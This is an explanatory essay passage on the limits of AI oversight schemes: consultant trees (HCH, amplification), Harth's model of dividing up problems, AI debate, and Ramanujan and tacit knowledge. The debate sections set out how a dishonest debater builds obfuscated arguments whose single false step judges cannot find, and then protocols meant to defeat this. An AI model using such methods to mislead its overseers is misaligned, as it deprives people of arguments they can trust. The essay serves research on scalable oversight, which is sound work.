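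Lechner and colleagues also found that a judge's mistakes can multiply the model's. On some problems, a model with a perfect judge makes d mistakes and then no more, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake. A single error can also change the tree's final answer. In the three-variable example, a wrong answer about x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1 changes it from true to false. How often such errors occur over many steps is an empirical question.

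### Abilities that more copies cannot raise

Even with pointers, a tree can only run programs that somebody can write down, and people may know things that no such program contains. Christiano calls a limit that results from this an obstruction. An obstruction divides the possible ways of answering questions into a weaker and a stronger group, such that no arrangement of copies from the weaker group is as good as a member of the stronger one.

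His example is a person whose brain holds a random "yes" or "no" for every possible string of bits. The only way to learn an answer is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. A copy that lives for one day can hear 86,400 bits. A trillion copies could report the answers for many strings of that length or less, but they could never give the answer for a string of 86,401 bits, because that answer is independent of the others.

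Nobody's brain works quite like this. If the answers were pure noise, losing them wouldn't matter, but they might reflect values that a person discovers only after long reflection. Christiano didn't think losing those answers would be a disaster, because an AI with a crude idea of human values could still avoid terrible outcomes and stay under human control while it learned more. He worried most about answers that help make accurate predictions, since a system that had them could outcompete one that didn't. Whether expert intuition is knowledge of this kind is a separate dispute.

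In 2016 he also described a possible obstruction that closely resembles his later estimate. In his example, copies who live for a day and have never seen calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could be brought to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies who somehow write correct sentences about it. He wrote that "this sounds like a hard problem", though two years later he was more hopeful.

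### Running a program that nobody understands

Hubinger's theorems don't settle which of these reactions was right, because each proof begins with a program that already solves the problem, and the consultants only have to run it. In science, finding that program is usually most of the work. A commenter on Hubinger's post observed that a computer can easily print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since the program can contain the proof. This doesn't help anyone who doesn't have the proof yet.

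A brute-force search for a 1,000-symbol proof in a 50-symbol alphabet would check about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates. This counts as success under the theorems because they set no limit on the amount of work.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues more hopefully that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. It supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument assumes that a slower thinker eventually succeeds, which is the point in dispute. It also concerns people who remember what they have learned. Still, it gives a better reason than brute force to expect real understanding, because each person makes progress by thinking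 about the problem.

The difference matters because the reason for using humans is their judgement. According to the FAQ, a tree can play Go by searching through continuations. On an empty board there are about six trillion ways to play the first five moves. A tree big enough to search to the end would play perfectly, although nobody in it would need to know what a strong position looks like. That is harmless in a board game, but a tree that chose an economic policy this way would be a poor guide to human judgement, since nobody in it would have judged the policy.

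Yudkowsky pressed this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he called the tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. As Yudkowsky put it, the man can't use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, kind and honest people who operate a Turing machine can't steer it towards good ends, even if they are free to write a different symbol whenever they see fit, because they don't know what the machine is doing.

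Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a dangerous computation without realising it, and that this would put researchers "back to square one". But he thought the danger comes from particular kinds of search for whatever scores highest, not simply from many people working together, and he hoped to make the tree more capable without using those kinds of search. The FAQ lists as one of the main open problems whether people can safely split up every task they care about without in effect building an AI "out of human transistors". Christiano later tried to say what success would require with the notion of ascription universality, which means that the tree knows everything that the computations inside it know.

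Another commenter on Hubinger's post argued that if no real machine can solve the problems a perfectly trained model would solve, then no real model is perfectly trained, and safety arguments that assume perfect training don't apply to real models. Hubinger broadly agreed, but thought this meant that researchers need guarantees for imperfect models, not that the schemes are hopeless.

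## Whether finding the right sub-questions can be divided up

When consultants follow a Turing machine, a fixed rule tells each of them what to ask next. When Hugh wants to know what laws govern the planets, he has no such rule and must come up with the sub-questions himself. A tree can do better than brute force only if his copies can share that work too. Rafael Harth, who finished a series of essays on factored cognition in January 2021, concluded that they mostly can't.

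### Thinking alone and thinking in a tree

Harth argues that people split problems into easier ones even in ordinary thought. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head usually can't see the answer at once, so they think first of an easier problem, 10 × 17, then of 2 × 17, and add 170 + 34 to get 204. People choose presents similarly, by asking what a friend's hobbies are or what she has complained about lately. So a person who thinks alone about a hard problem for a hundred years also splits it into sub-questions, as a consultant with one hour does, and both choose each question based on the answers so far. If the solitary thinker seems likely to get further, splitting the problem can't explain the difference.

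Harth finds two differences. The first is how often each person can switch between asking and solving. Someone thinking alone for a hundred years can switch millions of times, while a consultant with an hour might manage ten. Harth calls this limit on the consultant the alternating problem. But the consultant gets finished answers, each produced by a whole subtree, whereas the solitary thinker may give each question a few seconds and make only a little progress.

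The second difference is the translation problem. Consultants have to put everything they pass to each other into words, which the recipient then has to interpret. A subtree may work for 1,000 hours, but the consultant who called on it reads only its report. One of the main concepts in Harth's essays began as a footnote to another point. In a tree, the copy who had that idea would have been answering a question about the other point, and might have sent up the answer without the footnote. Context is also lost when consultants pass questions down, because a question includes only a little of what the person asking it knows. And reading a summary doesn't teach anyone a skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn.

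Some work produces a result that can be passed on in a few words. A player who studies a chess position for an hour learns many things that nobody could summarise briefly, but the answer to "How good is it to move the bishop to e5?" may be "terrible". Harth suggests that a piece of work feels like a separate sub-problem when the part of its result that matters elsewhere is short. A tree is good at problems that can be divided into such sub-problems, provided that someone finds how to divide them.

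### A model of growing understanding

Harth compares the two kinds of thinker by giving each problem a difficulty and each thinker a level of understanding that rises with every answer. A thinker solves a problem once their understanding reaches its difficulty. The result of the comparison depends on how much each answer adds to understanding.

Harth uses three examples from mathematics to argue that the harder a problem is, the smaller the fraction of its difficulty one answer covers. If the fraction were fixed, the same number of good answers, say ten, would solve any problem. A student who has to rewrite 1/(a + bi) as an ordinary complex number is almost finished after asking how to make the denominator real. In a harder exercise about "nilpotent" operators, asking what the word means is only a small step. Learning one more relevant fact brings a newcomer almost no closer to proving Goldbach's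 conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

Harth assumes that each answer adds a fraction c of the thinker's *present* understanding, because people who understand more ask better questions. A chess player who has studied several lines of play may notice that the same enemy bishop traps the queen in most of them, and then ask how to deal with the bishop, which the player couldn't have asked at the start. If understanding begins at 1, it reaches (1 + c)ᵗ after t questions.

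| Fraction each answer adds (c) | Understanding after 10 questions | Questions needed for difficulty 1,000 | Questions needed for difficulty 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.005 | 13,819 | 27,638 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 18 | 35 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,048,576 | 5 | 10 |

A consultant whose c is 0.5 needs 18 questions to solve a problem of difficulty 1,000, so one who can ask only ten fails. A solitary thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question needs about 13,800, but at five seconds each this takes 19 hours.

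Extra levels don't help the consultant, because the model already assumes that every answer from the levels below is correct. By induction, the tree can solve any problem up to a difficulty of 58. Above that, the consultant runs out of questions even with perfect helpers.

### How far to trust the model

The factor of a thousand is a guess, but its exact value hardly matters. If the solitary thinker gained only a millionth as much as the consultant, the problem would take 2.2 years instead of 19 hours, still a small part of a century.

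The assumption that understanding multiplies matters much more. If each answer added half a unit regardless of what the thinker already knew, a problem of difficulty 1,000 would need about 2,000 answers, in any order. Two thousand people who never spoke to one another could supply them, and others could add up the results. Some research can be divided this way, as when Hugh's copies compare a million pairs of physical facts and mathematical structures and can make each comparison without knowing the results of the others. Finding an equation for gravity is different, because researchers often learn what to try next from a failed candidate.

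There is also no reason for c to stay constant. It could fall, and Harth describes getting stuck as a familiar experience in which the next useful question doesn't come. If each answer added half as large a fraction as the one before, starting from 0.5, understanding would never exceed 2.4 times its starting level, even for someone who lived for ever.

It could also rise, which would favour the tree. A consultant whose helpers can solve problems of difficulty 50 can ask harder questions than one whose helpers can manage only 5, and the answers should be more useful. Three lemmas may be enough for Hugh to prove a conjecture, however hard it is, as long as they are the right three and his copies can prove them. The model instead fixes c regardless of what the tree below can do. This assumption is the model's weakest point, because the ceiling of 58 depends on it.

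Elsewhere Harth avoids this assumption by asking how hard it is to solve a problem with help from someone who can solve slightly easier ones. If this step gets no harder as the problems do, adding levels lets the tree solve problems of any difficulty; otherwise, there is a limit to how hard a problem it can solve. Nobody has measured which is the case for scientific problems, and the answer may well differ between them.

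### Handing the problem on

A consultant limited to ten questions can also use nine on the problem and the tenth to send their notes to a fresh copy, asking it to carry on. Ought's line of workers does this, and it changes the result of Harth's model considerably.

With c at 0.5, nine questions bring the first consultant to 38. If the notes conveyed everything, a second copy with nine more questions would reach 1,478 and solve the problem of difficulty 1,000. If the notes convey only a tenth of what their writer understood, the second copy starts at 3.8 and ends at 148, the third ends at 568, and the fourth reaches 2,184. Four consultants in a row can therefore solve a problem that one could not, even though 90 per cent of the understanding is lost at each handover.

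The outlook is worse if the limit is on how much a reader can absorb. Suppose nobody can take in more than ten units of understanding from notes in the time available. Each new copy then starts with at most ten units and ends with at most 384, so no line of copies reaches 1,000, however long it is.

So the translation problem is more serious than it looks, and the alternating problem is less so. The line works if notes on a hard problem convey a steady *share* of what their writer understood, and fails if they convey at most a fixed *amount*. Short lifetimes point towards a fixed amount, since an hour allows the same number of pages however much the predecessors knew. Good concepts and notation point the other way, because they let a reader take in more per page. A page that uses the derivative can hold what would otherwise fill a book of tables, but the reader has to spend some of the hour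 learning what a derivative is.

### Asking what to ask

A consultant who doesn't know what to ask next can ask a meta-question, which is a question about how to approach a question. For example, a consultant looking for a present for Hannah might ask a copy, "What is the best way to think about what to buy Hannah?" If the tree can divide up the search for questions in this way, most of Harth's argument fails.

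Harth gives reason to doubt that finding the right sub-questions can be divided up, since a good question often depends on the answers to earlier ones. The person shopping for Hannah might list things connected with her hobby, notice that she would choose a better version of each for herself, and only then ask what she likes but knows little about. A copy who has to recommend that question at the outset must go through the same steps first. Harth concludes that finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem.

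The other reason is translation. Later in the work, the consultant needs to ask how to go on given everything learned so far, and the copy can't answer without being told what that is. Asking how to think about the problem in general no longer helps, because the consultant asked that at the beginning.

Harth's evidence is the experience of writing the essays. Harth first asked what questions are about, and an early draft on "dependency graphs" answered a different question. Neither question turned out to be a good sub-problem, and Harth could see this only after writing the answers. This is one person's recollection of one project. It shows that Harth had to switch back and forth between choosing questions and answering them, but it doesn't show that no advice could have helped.

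The argument also doesn't support a claim as strong as "as hard as solving the problem outright", because imperfect advice can still be useful. In the model, advice that raises c from 0.5 to 1 increases the understanding reached after ten questions from 58 to 1,024. But if a consultant uses five of the ten on meta-questions, each of the other five answers must roughly quadruple their understanding for it to reach 1,000. Meta-questions put harder problems within reach, but at any fixed quality of advice, some problems are still too hard for ten questions. That limit goes away only if the advice improves as the problems get harder.

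A commenter objected that HCH could search through every possible way of splitting a question. Harth agreed that this would work in theory but excluded it as brute force, arguing that no trained model could imitate such a tree.

Strong HCH helps somewhat. With a pointer to the copy whose idea is in the footnote, a consultant could go back and ask what else that copy had noticed. Pointers also let a newcomer open only the notes they need, so the ten units cover more. But the newcomer has to judge which notes those are, and has to suspect that a footnote exists before asking about it. Harth thought strong HCH would fix little beyond the missing context, and was 85 per cent confident that Ought would not get such a structure to solve a textbook's hardest exercises.

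### When someone else supplies the split

Debate avoids the alternating problem because the human no longer has to find the questions. Harth describes an ideal debate as HCH plus an oracle that always gives the best way to split a problem. Someone who already has a proof arranges it so that others can follow it, as a professor does for students, and the human checks one piece.

Harth's example is a linear algebra exercise. Let T be a linear operation on vectors, which here are lists of seven numbers, and let I be the operation that leaves every vector unchanged. The exercise is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent, which means that no number of repetitions of this operation turns every vector into zero. A debater can split the proof into seven claims.

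| Claim | What the judge needs to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. For some number λ and some non-zero vector v, Tv = λv | To look up a theorem, without knowing why it is true |
| 2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v | An explanation of what T does to v |
| 3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| 4. Call that number α. Then α is greater than 0 | School algebra |
| 5. Claims 2 to 4 give (T² + T + I)v = αv | Some comfort with equations |
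| 6. Repeating the operation k times turns v into αᵏv, which is not zero | Little more than school algebra |
| 7. So T² + T + I is not nilpotent | An explanation of "nilpotent" |

If the opponent disputes claim 3, the judge can settle the debate without having heard of operators. A better version hides more by first stating only that (T² + T + I)v = αv for some positive α, and explaining where α comes from only if the opponent disputes this.

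A novice trying to find the proof, however, might waste several questions on what is special about the number seven, when all that matters is that it is odd. The theorem behind claim 1 holds in any odd number of dimensions, and the same proof works for all of them.

Harth also proved a small theorem about debates between perfect players. An honest debater can win on a question exactly when its answer eventually enters a collection of statements built in stages. The collection starts with the statements that the judge can verify directly. Each later stage adds every statement that a debater can explain using only statements already in the collection, where the explanation includes the claim that the statements used imply the new one. HCH has no such guarantee, because an easy explanation may exist that no consultant thinks of.

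This makes debate more promising than HCH as a way to check advanced work. It doesn't show that short-lived people could have produced the work, since the debaters supply all the ideas. A judge who has one day might confirm a step in the derivation of general relativity, but a debater would still have to supply the derivation.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, often can't find the false step in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had caused trouble in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

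Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater runs a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they could always tell, they could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times. In the debate about primes below 2⁴⁰, Bob could always identify a false half because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power.

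Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is easy and finding its factors is hard. They were more worried about a general method, in which the dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then asserts both that the claim is true and that it implies their answer.

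In formal logic the recipe works exactly. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not, so exactly one is false, and nobody knows which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim the same way, which gives four claims, then eight, still with only one of them false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one.

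An honest expert may also need a long argument in which every step matters, so a judge can't tell from length alone whether an argument is honest. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. On the final step where the two sides disagreed most, their probabilities were about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater. That is a lot of certainty to expect from judges whom the researchers had chosen partly because they had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

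The honest debater might object that the opponent's approach looks contrived, but if that impression comes from having solved many physics problems, they may be unable to convey it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many flaws. They expected many important decisions to rest on arguments of neither kind.

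The experiments covered a handful of questions. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. Still, the logical construction shows that the problem can arise in principle.

It also affects amplification. Barnes explained in the comments that the equivalent there is a split containing questions the model can't answer. Someone who sees only the top of such a tree can't tell it from a sound one, and checking the whole tree would take as much work as building it. Even a well-meaning consultant may split a question in a plausible way that leaves copies further down guessing.

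### Letting the critic say "I don't know"

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces the critic who must find a false sub-claim with an estimator who only assigns probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks the various combinations of true and false are. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one directly. Along the way, Alice wins points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.

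Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten sub-claims, of which one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can report that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and bet against his number. Most likely she picks a true one, and Bob's 90 per cent probability that it is true is only slightly too low. If she uses the same trick again, his error shrinks to about 1 per cent, so she wins almost nothing by obfuscating.

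Allowing Bob to be vague can hurt an honest Alice. If she presents a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps, a dishonest Bob can report that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the wrong one. His report implies that her conclusion is certainly false, even though his probability for each step is almost right. An honest Bob would give the same report about an obfuscated argument.

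*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For the proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000.

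The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim in her argument correctly and each split is ρ-stable, then over d rounds she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments make the method less useful, because it rejects some true claims, but not less safe.

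The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its proof relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. Bob's size also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Bob must also be able to draw on Alice's abilities. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving noted that a much stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which was corrected in July 2026.

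In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments very much. She argued that it was always possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated, but hard to keep the honest arguments that look the same. A proof that needs all its steps still fails the test, and she doubted that the protocol solved her original examples.

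The first attempt to train models this way didn't get far enough to test the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero. Provers often proposed sub-claims that had little to do with the claim they were splitting. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and they don't regard the theory as refuted. But their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the models' poor ability explains the failure at least as well.

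### How many checks an argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's estimates with random checks and gets stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts, using a measure equal to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that part.

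Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in truth most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so if Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a one in four chance of finding a false example. If he checks ten, he has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single false example could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

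The same odds apply at each level. An argument with five levels and 99 parts to each claim has about 9.5 billion final steps. If ρ is 4 at every level, a single run has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a false claim, so about 5,000 runs make detection almost certain. Bob doesn't have to know which parts are false, only how the argument fits together. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. This holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against dishonesty held only on average.

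The paper also proves that no set of rules can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such method needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to tell a sound argument from a flawed one with the same structure. When every step is necessary, ρᵈ is the number of steps, so checking the argument takes as much work as reading all of it. That is feasible for a proof of 1,000 steps, which 1,000 copies of Hugh could check in a day, but not for arguments far too long for anyone to write down, which debate had seemed to make checkable.

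Mathematics may avoid this limit, because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical sub-claims and debating only the claims that rest on noisy evidence. That could work well for general relativity, where a machine could check the derivations and people could weigh observations of Mercury and starlight. It wouldn't cover long informal arguments that depend on every step, like many in the physics experiments. Barnes has since said that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

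## Expert intuition that cannot be written down

A debater who has a proof can split it into steps for a judge, but somebody has to find the proof first, and the people best at finding proofs often can't explain how they do it. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether a tree of consultants could match Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who left nearly 3,900 results and credited his insights to his family goddess.

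### The house-number puzzle

Zhu's example is a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. (A continued fraction is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on.) He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

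The algebra behind his answer is short. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2. The whole street adds up to twice that plus x, which is x². It also adds up to n(n + 1)/2, so

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². If p stands for 2n + 1 and q for 2x, this becomes

p² − 2q² = 1,

which mathematicians call a Pell equation. Since p² is almost exactly twice q², the fraction p/q must be very close to √2. And √2 equals 1 + 1/(1 + √2), as anyone can check by multiplying out. Putting this expression in place of the √2 on the right, over and over, gives the continued fraction

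√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Stopping after successive steps gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70 and so on. Each fraction p/q is followed by (p + 2q)/(p + q). Moving from one fraction to the next changes the sign of p² − 2q², which starts at −1, so every second fraction solves the equation. Number theorists have proved that there are no other solutions.

| Fraction | Houses on the street (n) | The house (x) |
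|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses is in the range. The numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

Hugh's tree could find house 204 without any of this, because a copy can test each of the 451 possible values of n by checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. But nobody in the tree would learn that the puzzle is related to √2.

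### Checking a result and finding it

Zhu thought that reasoning in explicit steps was enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have confirmed most of them. A copy of Hugh could check the algebra above in an hour. But Zhu saw no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan, or any other mathematician, to their results.

Ramanujan couldn't have supplied the steps himself. G. H. Hardy, who worked with him in Cambridge, wrote in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (1921) that Ramanujan reached all his results, right or wrong, by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, and could give no coherent account of how he did so.

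Still, Ramanujan's thinking may have been less unusual than the legend suggests. An experienced number theorist could probably spot the Pell equation in the house puzzle within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. Ramanujan had also spent years on continued fractions, and Hardy considered him better at handling them than any other mathematician in the world.

The famous story about taxi number 1729 has a similar explanation. When Hardy mentioned that he had come in a taxi with that number, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who worked through the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks, points out that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes that Ramanujan worked out every result step by step.

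Hardy believed, though without much confidence, that all mathematicians think "in the same kind of way". He reported that Ramanujan relied more than most on numerical examples, and found patterns in partitions this way. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum, so 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 have 5, 30, 135 and 490 partitions, all multiples of 5, and the pattern continues forever. Hugh's copies could split up the work of calculating a table of these counts, and one of them could notice the pattern in an afternoon.

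But Hardy also wrote that he had never met Ramanujan's equal in insight into formulas. If Ramanujan was an extreme case of ordinary expertise, the tree has to reproduce only ordinary expertise, not a unique kind of mind, but Zhu's doubt applies to ordinary expertise too.

### Knowing everything that a process knows

Zhu's question tested an idea from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Suppose a computer program, C, finds theorems the way Ramanujan did. Christiano wanted the tree to know everything C "knows", including things C never states.

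An observer can ask the tree what it believes, but C may not answer questions, so the observer has to infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, the observer might conclude that it believes the time is worth more than the pawn. Christiano allows any reasonable way of making such inferences, as long as the inference doesn't itself do the difficult reasoning.

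The tree *epistemically dominates* C if an observer who hears what both believe always goes with the tree. Suppose that a chess program's moves imply a 90 per cent chance that White will win, while the tree says 60 per cent. If the observer still expects 60 per cent, the tree must already have taken into account whatever the program noticed. If the observer moves towards 90, the program knows something that the tree doesn't. Christiano writes the condition as

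𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Here 𝔼, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the expectations of the observer, the tree and the program, X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any simple fact about what the tree and the program believe. A question-answering scheme is *ascription universal* if, for each computation, it dominates that computation in this sense when given enough resources.

The purpose is safety. If C proposes a computer design with a hidden weakness, and C can tell that an attacker could exploit it, then a tree that dominates C can tell too and can warn people.

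Christiano also wanted the tree to need only slightly more resources than C. He hoped that for some fixed number k, a tree with a budget of kn could dominate any tree with a budget of n. In iterated amplification, the team that trains a model has only a few copies of it to work with. If understanding a model's work takes ten times as many steps as doing it, about ten copies are enough. If the number of steps grows with the square of the work, a model that takes a million steps needs an overseer that takes a trillion, which means a million copies, and the gap widens as the model improves.

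### What understanding might cost

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, doubted that the tree would need so little work. In a reply to Zhu, Dai guessed that the tree would have to take the theorem-finding program apart, work out why it succeeds, and reason the same way. Dai thought this was possible, but the work required could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the program. The consultants might have to understand a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to explain it, such as a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Evolution and practice gave Ramanujan his intuition without anyone explaining it, and training could give a program its intuition in much the same way.

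One of Christiano's own examples supports Dai. In it, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to maximise a certain quantity. There is a mathematical argument that this should tend to work, but the argument may be much harder to find than the program, and an understandable version may be much longer than the program. Christiano doesn't expect every good method to have such an argument.

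Christiano gets around this by relying on the program's record. If it has forecast well many times, the consultants have reason to trust its next forecast without understanding it. To learn the other information in the program, they would have to work out what the other numbers in its table stand for. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called the discussion speculative.

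Ramanujan's career shows how a good record can mislead. Most of his formulas were right, so consultants in a tree that had checked several hundred of them would have had good reason to trust the next. But according to Hardy, many of his early results about prime numbers were false. He had found the main terms of the classical formulas, but he overestimated their accuracy because he knew almost nothing about functions of a complex variable. To predict that his intuition would fail there, the consultants would need to know why it worked elsewhere, and that requires the kind of understanding Dai described, which takes a lot of work to acquire.

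Dai also argued more broadly that an overseer who understands everything a model does while training it is in effect programming it by hand, through many small adjustments, and that there should be faster ways to write a program. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know only which facts the model has learned. Fitting a straight line to data is much easier than choosing the line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. This reduces the overseer's work, but doesn't limit how much work is needed when the model has learned as much as Ramanujan knew.

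Another commenter suggested that the tree could reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. That might be enough for safety, but if the tree had to reject Ramanujan's work for this reason, it would gain nothing from his mathematics.

### Steps that nobody can see

Rafael Harth's essay *Intuition* argues that flashes of insight are not a special kind of thinking. Asked for 8 × 5, most adults get 40 without knowing how their brain produced it. Someone who catches a ball has no access to the calculation of where it would land. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a proof two minutes later, but the proof can't be what made them sure. In Harth's view, people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. They don't call the answer to 8 × 5 intuitive, because they could justify it by adding.

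If Harth is right, all thinking consists of steps that nobody can look inside, which the essay calls primitives, and experts just have bigger ones. A chess master can see at a glance that a position is bad, while a novice has to work through the moves. Ramanujan had a primitive that took him from a puzzle about houses to a continued fraction.

A tree can't break a primitive into simpler parts, so the consultants must either manage with the primitives they start with or acquire new ones. Harth thinks that new primitives usually come from talent and long experience, and mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours, which is probably not literally true. At eight hours a day, that would take 1,250 one-day lifetimes, and no consultant keeps what the previous one gained from practice.

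But many primitives take far less time. In a day, Hugh could learn to recognise a Pell equation and to think of √2 whenever he sees one. The tree can also often replace recognition with looking things up. Suppose 1,000 copies of Hugh each get the house puzzle, a page about a different mathematical technique, and a day to see whether the technique helps. The copy with the page on Pell equations has a good chance of solving the puzzle. The search takes less than three years of thought, a tiny fraction of what cousin_it's ten-level tree can provide.

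This works only if somebody has already described the technique. It also can't easily replace the fluency that guides an expert through each step of a long derivation. Short-lived consultants are therefore most likely to fail on primitives that take years to learn, are needed repeatedly, and can't be explained in a page.

### Building a laser from written instructions

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, argued that we know more than we can tell, and he called the knowledge we can't fully put into words "tacit knowledge." For instance, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

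In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how such knowledge spreads among physicists by following attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list against research grant applications, journal citations and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, and found no laboratory he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge, because the laser either worked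 or it didn't.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had already built a working laser. Two people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

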